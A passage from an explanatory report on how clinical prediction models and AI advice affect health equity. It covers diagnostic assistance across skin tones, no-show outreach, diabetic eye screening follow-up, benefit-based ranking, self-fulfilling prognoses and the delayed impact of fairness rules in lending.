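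However, the weaker version also widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by five points. Their accuracy improved on both, but less on dark skin. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. This difference between the two groups of doctors is clearer for the full list of diagnoses than for the leading diagnosis, where it could easily be due to chance.

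Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompts doctors to consider diseases they cannot rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. Groh adds in Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* that specialists weigh the model's advice against their extensive knowledge, while generalists accept it when it fits patterns they already know.

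The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but other results are consistent with it. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Two-thirds of primary care physicians said they had not had enough training in diagnosing skin disease in non-white patients, compared with one-third of dermatologists.

Most of the widening more likely came from primary care physicians adopting correct suggestions less often when the patient had dark skin (a lower value of a in the formula) than from bad advice. When the model was wrong, their leading diagnoses became only 1.2 points less accurate, and they replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion less than 2% of the time.

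In this simulation, doctors saw a single photograph and could not examine the patient or ask questions. The researchers also chose the eight main diseases partly because dermatologists expected diagnostic accuracy for them to differ by skin tone, so the results may not apply to skin disease in general. In a real clinic, referrals might correct some of the errors. Before seeing the model's advice, primary care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to want a dermatologist's opinion for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, which would help patients who completed the referral.

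There is little other research to compare with this result. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Eleven found lower accuracy on darker skin, but only Groh's team tested AI support. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

### A more accurate model and a narrower gap

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographs each, half of them of dark skin. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases also used in the earlier experiment, and the model's suggestions were right about 79% of the time.

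Clinicians' leading diagnoses were correct 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% with its help. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin was 4.6 percentage points without the model and 2.9 with it, or about two-fifths of overall accuracy compared with less than a tenth. But the plausible range for the second gap runs from 1.8 points in favour of dark skin to 7.6 points in favour of light skin, so the gap may not have narrowed.

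Xu's team, which includes Groh, attributes the different results to the models' accuracy. They report that the 84% accurate version in the earlier experiment also narrowed the gap among primary care physicians. One reason to expect this is that doctors who always followed a model would match its accuracy in each group, whatever gap they started with. When the advice is often wrong, doctors have to judge each suggestion themselves, and gaps in their own knowledge matter more.

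Doctors also seem to notice how good a model is. In the earlier experiment, the two versions gave the same suggestion for 236 photographs. Primary care physicians changed their diagnoses 61% of the time when the suggestion came from the stronger version and 54% when it came from the weaker one. A correct suggestion may therefore help less if it comes from a model that has made many other mistakes.

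### A chatbot and a patient with chest pain

A language model can also leave an existing gap unchanged. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4.

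| Average score | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The model's advice improved physicians' decisions by about 18 points for both patients. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared answers, so any difference in improvement on those questions would have come from the physicians. Goh and colleagues conclude that the model helped without introducing or worsening bias. But with only 25 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also tested only one case and varied race and sex together.

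The initial gap surprisingly favoured the Black woman. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, an earlier experiment with the same case, clinicians recommended the correct emergency referral in 22% of responses for the white man and 14% for the Black woman. Goh's team suggests that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that this kind of bias is inconsistent. Equal improvement leaves the initial gap in place, so it is a good result only if that gap was acceptable.

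### Wording, timing and content

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of a biased model's advice changes how far clinicians follow it. The researchers gave 438 clinicians summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians had to send either medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

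Some clinicians got no advice, some got advice from an unbiased model, and the rest got advice from a model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for risk of violence. In the table, an odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds of calling the police were 50% higher.

| Advice | Black man compared with white man | Muslim man compared with man of unstated religion | Model suggested police, compared with not |
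|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Biased recommendations created racial and religious disparities that were absent among clinicians without advice. Biased flags, which only noted a risk, had no significant effect, although the plausible range for Black men, 0.76 to 1.65, is wide enough to include a disparity as large as the one from recommendations. But clinicians followed the unbiased model much less closely when it gave flags instead of recommendations. Softer wording is therefore a sensible precaution when a team doubts its model, but it could lead clinicians to disregard good advice.

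The layout of the screen can also affect doctors' decisions. In the skin disease experiment, Groh and colleagues reversed the order of the three buttons for some doctors, so that the option to replace the leading diagnosis came last instead of first. These doctors chose that option nine percentage points less often. Their leading diagnoses were also less accurate, by 12 percentage points among dermatologists and seven among primary care physicians.

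Xu and colleagues had some doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and showed others the model's first. Average accuracy was about the same once both groups had seen the same information, but seeing the model's diagnosis first made doctors more likely to be wrong every time the model was wrong. The increase was largest, at 19 points, when a language model explained the suggestion. This is a rough measure of deference because each doctor saw only two or three wrong suggestions.

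Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports results suggesting that it may be better to make users commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. That protects against the model's mistakes. Whether it also makes care more equal depends on whether the model or the doctors have the larger gap between patient groups, because doctors who defer to a model take on its gap and those who ignore it keep their own.

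*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) proves that leaving group membership out of a prediction can increase disparities if the person using it has mistaken beliefs about the groups. Suppose a doctor believes that the risk of a disease is 20% in one group and 10% in another, when it is 15% in both. If a score that ignores group gives a patient a 15% risk, the doctor may take this as an average across both groups and keep treating them differently. Separate estimates of 15% for each group would show the doctor that the belief is wrong.

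Gillis and colleagues found some support for this in a non-medical laboratory experiment. Participants estimated people's scores on a maths test, using the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When the average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men overall, although the women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference disappeared. This means that removing race from a clinical calculator does not stop a doctor from mentally adjusting for it.

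### Who receives the advice

Patients may also benefit unequally from a model because they see different doctors. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how ear specialists and trainees responded when a model's diagnosis differed from their own.

| | Accepted the model's advice | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 50 of 76 (66%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
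| Senior residents | 157 of 187 (84%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Junior residents | 188 of 236 (80%) | 8 of 48 (17%) |

When doctors accepted the advice, they were right 96% of the time, so most rejections were mistakes. Junior residents were especially bad at judging when to reject it, though the numbers are small. If one group of patients mostly sees junior doctors, its joint error rate could be higher even if every doctor treats all patients alike. The same concern applies to the skin disease results, because the gap widened among generalists, and patients in areas without dermatologists depend on generalists.

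People without medical training are more easily misled. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell harmless moles from melanoma. When a language model explained the suggested diagnosis, accuracy rose by 13 points if the suggestion was right and fell by 21 if it was wrong. Without an explanation, accuracy rose by 9 points if the suggestion was right and fell by 15 if it was wrong.

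Wrong suggestions barely affected the primary care physicians' accuracy, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. Their task was much harder, and they were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so they had few correct answers to lose. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* provides a more informative comparison, reporting that medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did on the same task.

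Advice given directly to patients may not reach all groups equally. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave patients access to a chatbot, those who used it were disproportionately younger, male and employed. The researchers found no significant effect on other patients who saw the same doctors, so any benefit went mainly to the users.

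## What the flag triggers: interventions, access and follow-up

When a model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, a clinic can phone the patient and offer transport, or it can book a second patient into the same slot. The prediction is the same, but offering transport makes care easier to get, while double-booking makes it harder. Many clinics could do either. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, reports that Epic, whose electronic records cover more than 45% of Americans, supplies a missed-appointment model with its software.

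Black patients in the United States miss more appointments on average than other patients. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) links this to low income. A model that accurately predicts missed appointments will therefore flag a larger share of Black patients, and they will be affected more often by whatever the clinic does in response.

### Overbooking or a phone call

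Clinics overbook because an empty slot wastes a doctor's time. If two patients share a slot and each has a 90% chance of attending, both will turn up 81% of the time, and one will have to wait. If each has a 50% chance, both will turn up 25% of the time. Scheduling software that tries to keep waiting and idle time low will therefore tend to double-book the patients who are most likely to miss their appointments. But when a patient from the 50% pair does attend, there is still a 50% chance that the other will too, and one of them will have to wait.

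Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher risk of missing appointments. Standard scheduling systems minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. On the clinic's data, such a system made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The finding comes from modelled schedules, not a trial, and the size of the gap would vary between clinics.

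A false positive here means that a patient who kept their appointment waits longer to be seen. A developer could remove inputs that correlate with race, such as postcode and income, but Shanklin and colleagues explain that this would worsen the predictions and therefore the schedules. Samorani's team kept the predictions and changed the scheduling software to minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest. This eliminated the racial gap in waiting times at a similar overall cost, which methods that ignored race could not do.

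MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that serves many low-income patients, used no-show predictions to decide whom to phone. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the calls, which ran from January to September 2022 and covered adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. All of them got the usual automated reminders. Schedulers also phoned a random selection of patients and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who expected difficulty getting to the clinic.

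The model did not use race, and the researchers checked its calibration in Black and White patients before using it. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reports the results for 2,858 patients assigned to the calls and 2,982 assigned to standard care.

| Patients who missed their appointment | Standard reminders | Reminders and a call | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 36% | 33% | 3 points |
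| Black patients | 42% | 36% | 6 points |

The clinic prevented one missed appointment for about every 33 patients assigned to a call, and one for about every 17 Black patients assigned to a call. The overall drop was half as large as the drop for Black patients, so the rate of missed appointments must have fallen by less than 3 percentage points among other patients, and the racial gap narrowed. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) gives the reduction among Black patients as 36%, but that seems to be their rate of missed appointments after the calls. A fall from 42% to 36% is a reduction of about one-seventh.

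Tarabichi's explanation is that automated reminders reach fewer people in communities with poor internet access, and that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. In this trial, a false positive led only to an unnecessary call to the patient.

*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Philadelphia that found a similar pattern with a cheaper intervention. The trial randomised 59,994 high-risk patients at Penn Medicine to text messages alone or text messages and an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. Missed appointments fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, and completed appointments rose from 75.9% to 77.8%. Completion rose most among Black patients, which narrowed an existing gap.

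Reducing missed appointments does not always increase completed ones, which matter more to patients. A patient who cancels after a reminder no longer counts as a no-show but still hasn't seen a doctor, although an early cancellation can free the slot for someone else. Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed three randomised trials in which clinics phoned patients whom a model had flagged. In the median trial, the calls cut missed appointments by 39%. The only evidence on attendance came from one of those trials and suggested that the calls probably did not increase it.

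These trials don't show how much the model contributed, because they compared high-risk patients who got extra help with high-risk patients who did not. Flagel notes that no study has compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone. Targeting also means that patients whose predicted risk falls below a threshold don't get a call. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* cautions that, depending on where a clinic sets that threshold, patients in some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on outreach.

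### How losses add up after a positive result

Attendance also determines how much good a diagnostic model can do. Suppose a screening model has 90% sensitivity in each of two groups. Of the sick patients it flags, 85% attend a follow-up visit in group 1 and 55% in group 2. Of those who attend, 90% start treatment in group 1 and 80% in group 2, perhaps because the treatment costs too much or requires more visits.

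| Per 100 people with the disease | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Attend follow-up | 76.5 | 49.5 |
| Start treatment | 68.9 | 39.6 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, yet about 69 of every 100 sick people in group 1 get treatment, compared with about 40 in group 2. Changing one rate at a time shows which rate contributes most to this gap.

| Change in group 2 | People treated per 100 with the disease |
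|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| Raise sensitivity to 100% | 44.0 |
| Raise treatment after a visit to 90% | 44.6 |
| Raise attendance to 85% | 61.2 |
| Raise both attendance and treatment to group 1's rates | 68.9 |

A perfect model would add only about four people to those treated in group 2, while matching group 1's attendance would add more than 21. Even a worse model could help with better follow-up. With a sensitivity of 75% and attendance of 70%, 42 people in group 2 would get treatment, slightly more than with the original model.

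To do this calculation for a real programme, a team needs the attendance rate among flagged patients who have the disease. Clinics usually know only the rate among everyone flagged, including false positives. The two rates will differ if people with symptoms are more likely to come back. The calculation also leaves out people who never get tested, and many screening programmes lose the most people at that stage.

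### AI eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Early treatment often prevents blindness, so guidelines recommend regular eye exams. Many patients miss these exams because they usually require a separate trip to an eye specialist. With an autonomous AI system, a staff member photographs the patient's eyes during an ordinary diabetes appointment, and software reports whether disease is present without a doctor reading the images.

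*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which tested such a system. The trial randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, 35% of them Black and 47% covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group had the AI exam at the diabetes clinic, while the other got a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered.

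All 81 participants in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. A large difference is unsurprising because the AI group could have the exam on the spot, while the referral group had to make another appointment. Offering the exam immediately is the system's practical advantage, and the trial shows that education alone was a weak substitute for it.

The paper also reports that 16 of the 25 participants in the AI group with a positive result (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months, while follow-through was 22% across the entire referral group. These figures describe different kinds of patient, since few people in the referral group had any particular reason to suspect eye disease.

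A better comparison is how many of 100 young people with eye disease would reach an eye doctor. With referral alone, about 22 would. The system's sensitivity in young people was 86% in the team's earlier research, so it would flag about 86 of the 100. If 64% of those attended, about 55 would see an eye doctor. Because only 25 participants were flagged, the plausible range is wide, from about 37 to 69. The estimate also assumes that people with disease attend as often as other flagged patients, and a retina specialist's review of the images implies that only about 10 of the 25 had the disease.

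The AI system removed a racial disparity in who had received a diabetic eye exam. Before the trial, 35 participants had never had one, and 63% of them were Black, compared with 28% of those who had. Much of that difference reflected how recently participants had developed diabetes. Once staff offered the exam on the spot, everyone had it. But the nine participants who had a positive result and did not see an eye doctor were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the system solved the problem of access to the exam but not to the specialist.

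In the trial's referral group, 10 of 32 Black participants and 6 of 42 White participants completed an exam. The trial therefore did not show that AI narrows a racial gap in exam completion compared with referral.

How quickly patients get their results may affect whether they return. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes RAIDERS, a randomised trial in Rwanda in which all patients had the same AI exam and the groups differed only in how they got their results. Of 827 patients screened, 275 needed a referral. Some heard the AI result immediately, and the others got their referral advice later, after a person had graded the images. Attendance was 51.5% with immediate results and 39.6% with delayed ones. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it came from the timing and delivery of the result.

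*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a meta-analysis of six studies, includes a study of an American programme in which AI assisted human graders. With AI, 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% without it. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the gap.

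Even in organised programmes, most patients may not return for follow-up. Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, studied a network of 75 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania where ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs. Of 3,121 exams that called for a follow-up visit, only 32.3% led to one within six months. Among patients with severe retinopathy, the figure was 47%. The true rates may be somewhat higher because the study counted visits to outside clinics only if they appeared in the patient's record.

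Patients contacted on the same or next day had 63% lower odds of missing follow-up than those not contacted within 60 days. Contact after a month made no clear difference. Patients who are easy to reach may also be more likely to attend, so prompt contact may not explain all of the difference, but the Rwandan trial makes it more plausible that prompt contact helps.

Follow-up in Pennsylvania was almost identical for Black and White patients, at 32.2% and 32.1%. This is still a poor result, because about two-thirds of each group went without care. Equal follow-up also leaves more disease untreated in groups where retinopathy is more common, and Wolf and colleagues report that it is more common among racial and ethnic minorities.

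Clinics for underserved patients can lose contact with them. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes AI screening in Australian diabetes clinics and Indigenous health services. Staff referred 28 people for various eye problems but could later reach only 15, nine of whom had seen an eye specialist. The most common reason for not going was forgetting the referral, which a phone call might fix.

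Differences can also appear after treatment begins. *Loss to Follow-Up in Patients With Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* (Huang, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,961 people receiving treatment for advanced diabetic eye disease and found that 17% stopped attending. Black and Hispanic patients had higher odds of stopping, as did those who lived further away. A screening programme that counted only first visits to a specialist would miss these losses.

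### Why high risk does not mean high benefit

Most programmes give help to the patients with the highest predicted risk. Hospitals that enrol the sickest patients in care management do this, on the assumption that those patients will benefit most. But a risk score estimates what will happen without help. The benefit depends on how much the help changes that, which is called the treatment effect. For patients with characteristics x, it is

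treatment effect = P(bad outcome without treatment ∣ x) − P(bad outcome with treatment ∣ x)

Ranking by risk uses only the first term. If benefit rises in proportion to risk, as assumed in the statin calculations, this ranking identifies the patients who benefit most. It may not identify them if some causes of risk do not respond to treatment.

Suppose a clinic can phone only 100 of 200 patients. Half of the 200 lack transport, and the other half tend to forget their appointments.

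| Reason for missing appointments | Risk without a call | Risk after a reminder call | Risk after a call with free transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transport | 60% | 57% | 35% |
| Forgetting | 30% | 12% | 12% |

If the clinic ranks patients by risk, it will phone the 100 without transport and prevent three missed appointments. If it ranks them by the expected benefit of a reminder, it will phone the 100 who forget and prevent 18. If the clinic also offers free transport with the call, both rankings put the patients without transport first, and the clinic prevents 25 missed appointments.

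Now suppose that 80 of the patients without transport belong to group 2, while 80 of those who forget belong to group 1.

| Programme | Missed appointments prevented in group 1 | Prevented in group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder calls, ranked by risk | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Reminder calls, ranked by benefit | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Calls with free transport, ranked by benefit | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Ranking patients by how much a reminder would benefit them helps both groups more than ranking by risk, but group 2 gets only 20 of the 100 calls and group 1 gets most of the gain. A clinic that offered only reminders might conclude that group 2's patients respond poorly to outreach, when reminders were the wrong kind of outreach for them. Free transport costs more than a call, so a clinic with a fixed budget might help fewer people by offering it. Even so, the choice of intervention makes a larger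 difference to group 2 than the choice of ranking.

In practice, programmes seldom know why each patient is at risk. Flagel argues that they could learn more from replies to automated reminders, which most systems discard. A patient might reply, for example, that they have no transport. Before designing its automated call, the team at Penn Medicine surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments. The most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing about the appointment.

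For simple reminders, predicted risk has been a reasonable guide to benefit. Kavanaugh and colleagues found the largest reduction in missed appointments in the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018), a randomised trial at 25 primary care clinics, found that two reminders worked better than one, particularly for high-risk patients. These results support sending reminders to the patients most likely to miss appointments, but they do not show how many more visits a clinic could save by ranking patients on expected benefit rather than risk.

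Some health programmes have begun to rank patients by how much an intervention is expected to help them. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning*, cite a model by Kraus and colleagues that allocates preventive diabetes care according to how much it is predicted to reduce each person's risk. Flagel describes a programme in India that sends automated voice messages to expectant and new mothers. It has too few health workers to phone everyone who might stop listening, so software uses the results of past calls to choose whom to phone each week. In a field study of 23,003 women, these calls reduced drops in engagement by about 30% relative to the control group. This is good evidence that the calls worked when allocated this way, but the comparison cannot show whether ranking the women by risk would have worked as well. The result also concerns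 whether women listened to the messages, rather than whether their health improved.

### The difficulty of estimating benefit

The main objection to ranking patients by benefit is that nobody can observe it directly. A patient either gets a call or does not, so one of the two outcomes needed to calculate the benefit is always missing. Researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing different people, which takes far more data than estimating risk.

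If about 40% of a group's patients miss their appointments, a clinic can estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points (95% margin of error) with a sample of about 1,000. Estimating the effect of a call with the same precision takes about 4,100 patients, half of whom get the call. A 3-point margin is small compared with a 40% risk, but it is half the size of a 6-point effect. If the group makes up 5% of a clinic's patients, a trial that enrolls patients at random would need about 82,000 people to include 4,100 from the group.

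One example of this imprecision in Flagel's review is REINFORCE, a trial in which software learned which text messages helped each person with diabetes take their medicine. Average adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than without messages, but with only 60 patients, the plausible range was 1.7 to 27.1 points. A trial that small could provide almost no information about differences between ethnic groups.

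When a model has too little data on a small group, it often uses the average effect for everyone. This can understate the group's benefit, as it would for patients in group 2 if the clinic had tested free transport mainly on people with cars. It can also overstate the benefit and send patients for treatment that does little for them. Risk scores have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because every patient with a recorded outcome helps to estimate risk.

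Using old records instead of a trial is also a problem because patients who got help usually differed from those who did not. Park and colleagues faced this when they studied a Pennsylvania health system that contacted patients who were overdue for colorectal cancer screening and had a high predicted risk of the disease. Two-year mortality was 12.1% among flagged patients and 7.9% among the rest. Flagged patients were older and more likely to have cancer to begin with, so the difference does not show that the programme caused deaths.

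The researchers therefore compared patients just above and just below the risk cut-off, who should have been similar apart from the outreach. They estimated that the programme raised the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within six months by 6.9 percentage points and lowered two-year mortality by 6.2 points.

The first estimate is plausible, but the second is hard to attribute to finding cancer. Only 6.4% of flagged patients had colorectal cancer, and most of them would not have died of it within two years. Outreach may have led to other useful care, or the estimate may be too high by chance. Even a sound estimate of this kind applies only to patients near the cut-off. It can help a health system decide whether to contact slightly more people, but not how to rank patients whose risks are far above or below the cut-off.

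A health system can get better evidence by randomising patients at every level of risk. For preventive care appointments, the NYU Rapid RCT Lab sorted patients into four groups by their predicted likelihood of scheduling a visit, then randomised each group's patients to outreach or no outreach. This shows whether the patients least likely to book are also the ones a call helps most. To answer the same question for a small ethnic group, a health system would need to recruit extra members of that group or combine its results with those of other systems.

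## How treatment decisions alter later data and outcomes

A model can look less accurate because clinicians prevented the outcomes it predicted. If it warns that a patient with a serious infection is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure, and the team gives fluids and steroids that keep the pressure stable, the warning counts as a false alarm in the data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to describe a model that becomes a "victim of its own success". If treatment works better in one group than in another, that difference will also distort any comparison of the groups' error rates.

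### Prevented cases that count as false alarms

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. In each group, the model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, so it satisfies equalized odds. Clinicians treat every flagged patient, but treatment works better in group 1, perhaps because it starts sooner.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment | 80 | 80 |
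| Cases that treatment prevents | 60 | 20 |
| Recorded cases, flagged and unflagged | 40 | 80 |
| Measured sensitivity | 20 of 40 (50%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Measured false positive rate | 150 of 960 (16%) | 110 of 920 (12%) |

A reviewer would conclude that the model works worse for group 1, which gained three times as much from it. If s is the true sensitivity and e is the share of flagged cases that treatment prevents, then

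measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (1 − se)

If every patient the model flagged received a treatment that always prevented the outcome, measured sensitivity would be zero, because the model's correct predictions would be recorded as false positives. This effect can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose treatment lowers measured sensitivity in group 1 to 50%, from a higher true value. If the model's true sensitivity in group 2 were only 50% and treatment there did nothing, measured sensitivity would be 50% in both groups.

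### Poor prognoses that come true

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis because the treatment is scarce or has harsh side effects. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, report that doctors use prognostic scores to make such decisions in small cell lung cancer. They prove that this kind of policy can harm patients while the prediction model appears to become more accurate.

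"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" uses as its main example an imaginary cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model trained on past records correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre stops treating patients with fast-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who benefited most from it.

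Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with it and 20% without it. Suppose also that fast-growing tumours are more common in group 2.

| Per 100 patients | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 40 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 30 | 60 |
| Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | 54 | 48 |
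| Survivors under the new policy | 48 | 36 |
| AUROC before the change | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| AUROC after the change | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The new policy increases deaths in both groups and doubles the survival gap between them, yet the AUROC rises in both. With only two possible scores, the AUROC for predicting survival is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In group 2 before the change, 24 of the 48 survivors had slow-growing tumours (a sensitivity of 50%) and 36 of the 52 patients who died had fast-growing ones (a specificity of 69%), so the AUROC was 0.60. After the change, patients with fast-growing tumours die more often, so tumour growth more clearly distinguishes survivors from patients who die.

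The paper calls a model harmful if some group of patients fares worse than under the old policy, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once clinicians use it. The proof covers a model with one yes-or-no input, in a clinic that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only patients who score above a threshold. It assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. The input divides patients into two groups, and only one group's treatment changes, so the AUROC rises if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. For a treatment that helps both groups, there are four possibilities.

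| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Rises | Harm |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Rises | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Falls | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Falls | Benefit |

A reviewer can therefore conclude little from a change in AUROC without knowing what the clinic did before. The model's accuracy on old data does not help either, because these conditions do not depend on it. In the paper's simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models arose without extreme treatment effects, and for some of them AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

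Calibration is more informative. The model in the example still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, when only 20% now survive. In the setting of the proof, a model that was calibrated before clinicians adopted it stays calibrated afterwards only if its use changed no outcomes, so a hospital cannot expect a useful model to stay calibrated. To interpret a loss of calibration, the hospital needs to know whether patients did better or worse than predicted, and whether anything else changed at the same time.

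The paper used no patient data, so it shows that this kind of harm can occur, but not how often. Real clinics also rarely treat everyone or no one. Still, the risk is greatest for patients who have had poor care. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and if clinicians respond by withholding an effective treatment, those outcomes will get even worse.

### How parity rules can lower credit scores

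A parity criterion also changes who gets treatment, and so it too can change later outcomes. The best-known analysis of this concerns bank loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what happens to a disadvantaged group's average credit score after one round of lending. Borrowers who repay gain points and those who default lose them. The change in the group's average score is

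Δμ = sum over all scores x of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that someone with that score gets a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero, and declines if it is negative.

In the paper's simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank needs a higher chance of repayment, above 80%, to expect a profit.

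Suppose a disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the bank's customers. Of every 100 members, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Among the other customers, 80 of every 100 have a 90% chance and 20 have a 40% chance.

| Lending rule | Loans per 100 members of the disadvantaged group | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.50 |
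| Best for the group's scores | 50 | +12.75 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −5.25 |
| Equal opportunity | About 85 | −8.40 |

The bank wants to lend to 80% of its other customers, a share that includes 90% of those who would repay. Under either parity rule, its most profitable choice is to keep doing so and match the rate in the smaller group, even though that means lending to people who will probably default. The smaller group's average score falls if the bank makes more than about 71 loans per 100 members.

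A parity rule that raised lending only from 20 to 50 would have helped the group. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups' sizes and scores. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank already lends to a larger share of likely repayers in that group than in the other.

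The researchers also ran simulations with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times that profit. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

### What carries over from lending to medicine

Selecting more people for treatment can hurt those selected, as when a clinic treats low-risk patients in one group to match another group's sensitivity.

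Other parts of the analysis fit medicine less well. Someone who is refused a loan keeps roughly the same credit score, but a sick patient who goes without treatment may get worse. Liu and colleagues note that Δ(x) can be replaced by the difference between the effects of selection and non-selection, which in medicine is the treatment effect. They also assume that people with higher scores gain more from selection, which may not hold for risk scores because treatment does not always help the highest-risk patients most.

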